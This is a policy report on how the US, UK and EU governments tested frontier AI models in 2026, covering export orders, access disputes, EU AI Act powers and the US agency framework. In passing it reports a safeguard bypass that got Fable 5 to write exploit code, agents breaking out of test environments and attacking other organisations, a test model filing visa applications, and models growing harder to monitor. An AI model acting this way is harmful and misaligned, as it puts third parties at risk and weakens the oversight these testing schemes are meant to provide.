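Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

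The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5's foreign users had to wait for further talks between Anthropic and the government.

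There is little doubt about these events. Anthropic published the terms of the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick confirmed the relaxation, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

UK AISI had already tested both models by then, so the order did not stop its pre-release work. But the order's wording covered British government testers as it did other foreigners. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give American agencies more early access to its models and safeguards, and to have its engineers work alongside the government's evaluators.

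#### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released two upgraded models on 1 September, Fable 5.1 for general sale and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to Byrne that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 and added that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

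On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had gone further, with its Office of the National Cyber Director asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The evidence for this request is weaker than for the June order. An unnamed American official explained the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. According to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

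Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, which treated the decision as a sign that the company was complying. Anthropic may have been following the same request, or it may still have been negotiating foreign access to the Mythos models after June. In its announcement, the company said only that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners.

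#### October: access returns

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. Reuters could not immediately get comment from President Trump's representatives or the two companies, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that Britain would be able to test the most powerful models before release. He said UK AISI was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

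A minister had confirmed the result on the record, but the only model he named was Google's, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The December report is better evidence that the institute was receiving OpenAI's models again. It covers no Anthropic model, so it does not show whether British testers have had access to the Mythos models since.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from its release.

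Britain seems to have won the reversal by persuasion. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology.

### Who should test first

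The American official reasoned that the companies are American, and that the government wants to review their models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The Zero Energy results make this a serious argument. If a new model can take over a well-protected network for a few hundred dollars, the first government to learn of it has a brief chance to repair its own systems before others find the same weaknesses. American agencies can also test a model against sensitive American networks that they would never show to a foreign institute.

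It is also reasonable, for security reasons, to keep the group of testers small until somebody knows how dangerous a model is. Testers often need the version with its safeguards off, which is the worst one to have leaked or stolen.

The argument is strongest while only the developer and the testers can use the model, because allies lose some preparation time but face no new attacks that use it. The argument is weaker once the model is on general sale, because foreign criminals can look for ways around its safeguards while an allied government's testers still lack the version that would show what the model can do without those safeguards.

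A British government spokesperson replied in Mint that "these risks do not stop at national borders". By early December AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The attack on the department had kept millions of people from many of its online benefit services for days. An American review might establish that American systems are ready for a new model, but it would not establish whether British systems are. British defenders also need the warning before attackers have the model.

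An outside tester may also find evidence that the first one misses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British science department's annual report, say that UK AISI's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Fixing these protects American users as much as British ones. A second opinion could also have helped in the June dispute, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon researchers' method was and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it. UK AISI had just spent weeks testing the same safeguards. It relies on Anthropic's goodwill, so it was not neutral, but it was less involved in the dispute than either side.

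The American and British positions conflict less than the September headlines suggested. The United States mainly wants to test models first, and Britain wants access before release, so a developer could satisfy both by giving a model to American agencies and then to UK AISI before releasing it. This may have been the earlier practice. The American official described domestic review as the policy for every new frontier model, yet British testers had worked on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases.

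### What changes when Britain comes second

A tester who is shut out can test only the public version of a model, or nothing if the developer never releases the model to the public, as with Mythos 5.1. Getting access second is much better, because the tester can still measure the model's full abilities and may still influence the release.

The main drawback is that British and American testers have to share limited time. If a company sets aside 20 working days for outside testing and American agencies use 15, UK AISI would have five left, about as little as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That may be enough to run an existing test but not to investigate a surprising result. The company could postpone the release, but it would then bear the burden of the extra testing.

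The model may also have changed by the time UK AISI receives it. If the first testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, UK AISI tests the fixed version. This is a useful check on the fix, but a clean result would not show whether the first testers had judged the original flaw correctly. In June the US Commerce Department's testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic changed them, a comparison that a tester with only the later version could not have made.

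Much would depend on what the Americans shared. If British testers had the American findings, they could skip what had already been covered and look for gaps. But the findings might also influence their judgment, as the automated judge's verdicts may have influenced reviewers in the Network's multilingual exercise. UK AISI could reduce this risk by recording its own conclusions on a few central questions before reading the American ones.

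Testing models second is also of little use to Britain if the American review has no deadline. The review could then run until the day of release, which would shut Britain out in practice even if nobody had refused it access. The reported October reversal lets developers share models with UK AISI before release, but it doesn't set the order of testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a presidential order of 2 June provides for a voluntary preview by the US government ahead of any other trusted partner. Britain will therefore probably come second for the models the order covers. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so British officials may not be able to predict which models those are.

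A British law could not fully solve this. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help if a company were reluctant to grant it. But a company under an American export control order like the one in June, which Anthropic obeyed at once, would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that UK AISI rely less on early access, support Britain's private testing industry, and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think the institute is well suited to be an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. The research and industry support would be useful no matter who tests models first, but they could not easily replace early access. An institute that rarely sees the newest models would struggle to build tests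 that are hard enough for them. Zero Energy was too easy when it was first used, even though the institute had early access.

Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and hopes for a global agreement. Trump has rejected technology executives' calls for coordinated global regulation, but his AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

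## The European Union's legal power to test models

The European Union has tried to legally require developers to give testers access to their models, whereas Britain's testers need the developer's permission and, as became clear in 2026, the US government's too. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, they apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

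### Which models, and what their developers owe

The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

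The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold set in the 2024 text. The Commission can change the threshold as models advance. According to European Commission guidance, it can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these duties still apply to models released under an open licence, so they can cover the strongest Chinese open-weight models too. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

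It is less clear how far developers must use outside testers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called outside testing an obligation under the Act. The Commission derives this obligation from the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the details are in the voluntary code of practice. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, but one that has not might well contest the obligation.

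### From a suspicion to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that an American model, already on sale in Europe, can take over well-defended company networks. The suspicion might come from a news report, a whistleblower or the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can send the Office a formal alert about a model.

The Office would probably begin by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A company that quickly strengthened its safeguards might never face a formal step.

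If talks failed, the Commission could use Article 91 of the Act to demand documents, including the company's own test results, and any other information needed to judge whether the company had met its duties. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to test the model itself. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, but does not need its consent. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents have proved insufficient. That condition does not apply when it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, so it could then move to testing fairly quickly. The company would again receive a reasoned request with a deadline.

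*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission can ask for. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can extend to everything the company's own employees can see. This amounts to compulsory white-box access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

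The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or recruit others through a public call and keep a standing list. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

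If the tests confirmed the suspicion, the Commission could require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases it could have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In an emergency it could order interim measures before opening any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require both a risk of serious damage and a finding that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act. Because a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach, the Commission would have to identify a duty that the company seemed to have neglected, such as properly assessing its model's hacking ability.

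The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that ignoring an information request or obstructing an evaluation can lead to the same maximum fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company also has a right to see the documents behind the findings. With these steps, a fine is likely to take far longer than the few months a model stays at the frontier.

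#### Before release

The powers are least certain before a model's release, when testing is most useful. Article 92 does not mention release, although The Next Web reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the region. The Act also generally exempts developers' pre-release testing, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

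The Office does have some leverage before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model in the systemic-risk class, so the Commission can start asking questions months before launch. An interim order could also stop a launch. But the Commission has yet to establish that it can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model for testing.

The same uncertainty affects the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested a way round the exemption, which is that the companies might have failed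 to assess risks properly during their internal research.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

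Most of this activity had little to do with dangerous capabilities. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received the second set, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

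*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their agents are doing. This limits what the Commission can learn by demanding documents, because a company cannot hand over a record of something it never noticed.

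In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So far, the Commission does not seem to have evaluated any model under Article 92 or fined any developer under these rules.

### Access to the restricted models

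In 2026, the models that governments most wanted to test were those that developers kept from the general public. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of these, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. UK AISI had already tested another, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about that model without gaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

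Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos. Months of negotiation followed over the type and extent of access, and the US order in June against foreign users made the talks harder. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

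The Commission already had its legal powers when Mythos 5 arrived, but it credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The powers may still have helped, since a company has more reason to cooperate when a regulator could compel it. They may also have been hard to use in this case, because they apply to models offered in the EU, and Anthropic could have argued that it was not offering Mythos 5 there while American restrictions kept foreign institutions out.

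The access also went to ENISA, which cannot order Anthropic to do anything. The AI Office can, but there is no public sign that it has tested Mythos 5 itself. ENISA supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office, so its findings may well reach that office. Still, the EU seems to have recreated a small gap between expertise and authority, even though its law puts testing and enforcement in one office.

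### Power without enough testers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people.

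A legal right to a model's weights is of little use to an office that cannot examine them. UK AISI took months to build one test, Zero Energy, which covers only hacking. The AI Office relied on other institutes' designs for the hacking tests it ran with the Network. It also has to cover biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, while its staff read replies from dozens of companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

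In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, several research groups and academics made the related complaint that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including reported test results and the amount of computation used.

The usual reply is that the Office does not need to employ all its testers. The Act allows outside experts for this reason, and members of the scientific panel receive pay for tasks the Office gives them, under rules published on EUR-Lex. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

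Sixty panel members and a standing list could give the AI Office specialists in fields where it could never justify a full-time team. But the best evaluators of frontier models tend to be people who have already worked with the developers. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission has to weigh them when it judges independence. If it is too strict, it will rule out many of the people with recent experience of these models, and if it is too lenient, the company being tested will have grounds to attack the findings.

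The Office would also have to direct the outside experts by choosing the question and specifying the access, and then defend the result against a company that knows its model far better. Forty people are probably enough to manage one or two serious evaluations this way, but not to test every important release. The Commission has not announced appointing any outside expert under Article 92 and does not seem to have published results from testing it contracted out, so nobody can yet say how well the arrangement works.

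Meanwhile, the Office is trying to improve the tests that developers commission. In July 2026, the Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the aim is to have evaluators with relevant expertise who are free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This approach costs the Office much less than testing models itself, but the developer would normally still choose and pay the evaluator.

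### Whether developers will avoid Europe

A company that dislikes the EU's powers can release its model in Europe late, or not at all. The best evidence comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, which compared the release of 375 language models between June 2018 and May 2026. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?* reports that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

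The European rules that led developers to hold models back were mostly about data protection, and the study ended before the AI Office could enforce anything. The researchers expect any effect of the AI Act to appear only in later years. Britain's data protection law is similar to the EU's, and they attribute the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, the AI Office could avoid some delays by telling companies early what tests it expects and how long they will take.

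The evaluation powers themselves give developers little reason to delay a release, because the Act does not require the Commission's approval beforehand. A company can launch a model and deal with any investigation afterwards. The threat of a large fine or of having to withdraw the model could still make a cautious company delay, particularly if it was unsure whether its own risk assessment was good enough.

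A developer that stays out of the European market loses revenue there, so the threat of exclusion matters to companies that sell widely. It matters much less to a company that restricts its most dangerous model to a few American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Such a model could still harm Europeans if it escaped during a test or a thief stole it, and the AI Office would have little legal power over its developer until then. The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

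## How the United States divides responsibility for testing

Most of the developers that the EU's AI Office might investigate are American, but the United States has no law like the AI Act. Federal agencies can test a frontier model if its developer agrees or if anyone can download it. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, nine federal bodies have some part in governing frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether to release them.

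| Body | What it can test | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | Models that companies submit, and open-weight models | Nothing about a release, though it can advise |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking ability, using a classified benchmark | Which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps design the classified benchmark | How civilian federal agencies must protect their systems |
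| Energy Department | Whether a model could help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Nothing about a release |
| Treasury Department | No models | Shares the lead on the early-access framework |
| White House cyber and science offices | No models | Advise on which models are covered, and coordinate agencies |
| Commerce Secretary | Has CAISSI to call on | Export controls, which can cut off foreign users |

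### The testers

CAISSI has the most experience testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the director of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, including voluntary standards, security research and national security evaluations. CAISSI can tell a company about a flaw, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but it cannot make the company fix the flaw.

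The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects the American government's most sensitive ones. Its staff should therefore be good at judging whether an attack devised by a model is new or dangerous. CISA defends civilian government networks. It has no power over a model's release, but after an alarming test it could issue a binding directive ordering other federal agencies to repair their systems.

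The Energy Department tests whether AI models could contribute to the spread of nuclear and radiological weapons, a danger that the other agencies would struggle to assess. Its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for this risk in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Evaluators who don't know how the weapons work may be unable to tell a useful answer from a plausible mistake. Evaluators with that knowledge cannot publish their questions.

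The government and Anthropic also jointly developed classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This seems a good way to turn secret knowledge into a safeguard companies can use, since a filter need not contain the weapons designs behind it. The Asia Society considers these tests the only classified evaluations of frontier models that any part of the government has run as a continuing practice, but the known tests cover only one developer.

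### The coordinators

Two White House offices coordinate much of this work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, handles cyber policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, has mostly promoted AI. The cyber office played a large part in drafting the June order, which the Asia Society describes as a bid to lead on frontier models. The Asia Society doubts that the office is a natural leader, because the office's work centres on defending networks, while frontier models also raise questions about biological weapons and loss of control.

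The Treasury is a less obvious participant. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, has the president's confidence and a long-standing interest in AI, but only a small staff working on it. The order also assigned the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

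The strongest power the American government has used against a released model comes from export law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on it for his June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His department also houses CAISSI, so it arguably has both the expertise and the authority. But no published rule connects a CAISSI test result to an export restriction, and as far as is publicly known, no CAISSI finding prompted the order.

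### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House was considering several ways to examine new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one option was a formal government review, and that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the government this early access without a veto. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

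Suppose an American company has nearly finished a model. It plans to give the model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March, so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems, and to put it on general sale on 1 April.

The company would first ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials would answer using a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability, which the order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop in consultation with the White House offices and NIST. The NSA's director decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others. The government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the company has no right to see its model's results.

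If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. In this example, those partners are the banks and power companies, so government access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public release. A company that offered only two days would still be taking part, and a company could offer none without breaking any rule.

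The company and the government would then choose the trusted partners together. The order aims to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so the idea is to give defenders a head start. Such a head start makes good sense for models as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose the testers find on the twentieth day that the model can take over a well-defended network. They can warn the company, ask it to wait, and help federal agencies and infrastructure operators prepare. They cannot use the order to stop the release, because it cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

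However, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick used one against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A company would have to consider that precedent before ignoring a serious warning. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". That may be a fairly strong incentive for a large American developer, but it is a poor substitute for a rule specifying in advance which findings would justify a delay.

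#### What the order leaves out

The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never be covered. The Energy Department's tests and CAISI's agreements can address some other risks, but the order does not connect them to the 30-day review. The order also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with whatever funds Congress has given them.

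The Congressional Research Service notes that the review could also miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both shapes the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies still make the final decision.

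These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on the developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. They would probably catch technical mistakes like those the Network found in its pilot. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department sponsors them and they already work with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking.

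### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order required officials to turn early access into a working framework within 60 days, and they met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

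The text of the White House's framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even the participants may not have a copy. Sources told Axios that participants could not scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting and were essentially working from memory (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

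The known details of the framework come from unnamed people who attended briefings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict employees' access and log who used them. Officials from across the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. This could protect against one team's mistakes, but it may leave nobody responsible for the conclusion.

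Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Late testing produces results for nearly the same model that customers will use, but a serious flaw is expensive to fix at that point, and the company may already have announced a launch.

The definition of a covered model seems to have become vaguer. The order bases it on a threshold of hacking ability, but Axios' sources described a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either. According to one source, the government's approach is to tell companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The classified benchmark may let the NSA determine whether a model is covered, but a company has to decide whether to approach the government before it knows the result.

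The framework also excludes open-weight models. An early-access scheme for cooperative American companies could hardly cover Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, as a lobbyist pointed out to Axios. CAISSI can still test open-weight models after their release.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a published threshold could reveal which attacks American agencies consider difficult or how they carry out their own. This doesn't explain why the confidentiality rules, the procedure for submitting a model or the criteria for trusted partners also have to be secret. A smaller developer needs that information to decide whether to take part. The largest companies may have seen only a modest change in practice, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to build on evaluations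 already under way.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Trump described the approach as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor examines the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees fixes to the controls.

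This could fill part of the gap that the June order leaves, because the accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that gain access to systems they should not. The external auditor could examine the company as well as the model, as METR did at Anthropic. But the commitments are voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

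The accord therefore makes the purpose of government testing less clear. If companies choose their own auditors, someone outside the companies needs to judge whether the auditors are competent, and CAISSI would be an obvious candidate. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Congress and the states may settle some of these questions by law. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, Illinois requires safety audits, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent evaluation.

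Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group meant to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them directly runs a body that tests models, although Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

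The force soon went further than the accord. In October it told companies they had to report and fix security incidents, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to comply.

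### CAISSI's difficult year

NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names the institute's first leaders, including director Elizabeth Kelly and head of AI safety Paul Christiano. When the Trump administration re-established the institute as CAISI in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but his department kept testing among the centre's duties. It also told the centre to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and to represent American interests abroad.

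In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but within days replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. The department said it had decided to go in another direction, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to the Asia Society, the White House pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon.

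Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce Department official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reports that the White House had removed Fall too, and asked the department to explain. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

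CAISSI also stopped publishing its evaluations. On 1 May it had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to pause such reports while they implemented the executive order. A letter that month from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal story about the White House reining in CAISSI. In August, Khanna asked why CAISSI had been unable to publish and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

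Khanna could quote a preliminary finding by CAISSI and UK AISI that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking, so some of the centre's work was reaching the public. But in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

A pause would have been understandable if officials wanted to check whether old reports revealed anything about the new classified benchmark. It is harder to justify five months later, especially for open-weight models that anyone can test. Without the reports, outsiders can't check CAISI's methods, and defenders lose a source of warnings.

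Funding also constrains CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This need will likely grow as testing shifts from chatbots to agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers can miss a serious mistake if they check only whether an agent reached the right result. They have to examine every step, and the Network's agent tests suggest that automated judges are not yet reliable enough to do this alone.

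### The move to the White House

In October a White House official told the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CNA, which relayed the story, added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

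Critics fear that political staff could now influence findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons, or soften those findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will increase secrecy and reduce attention to risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

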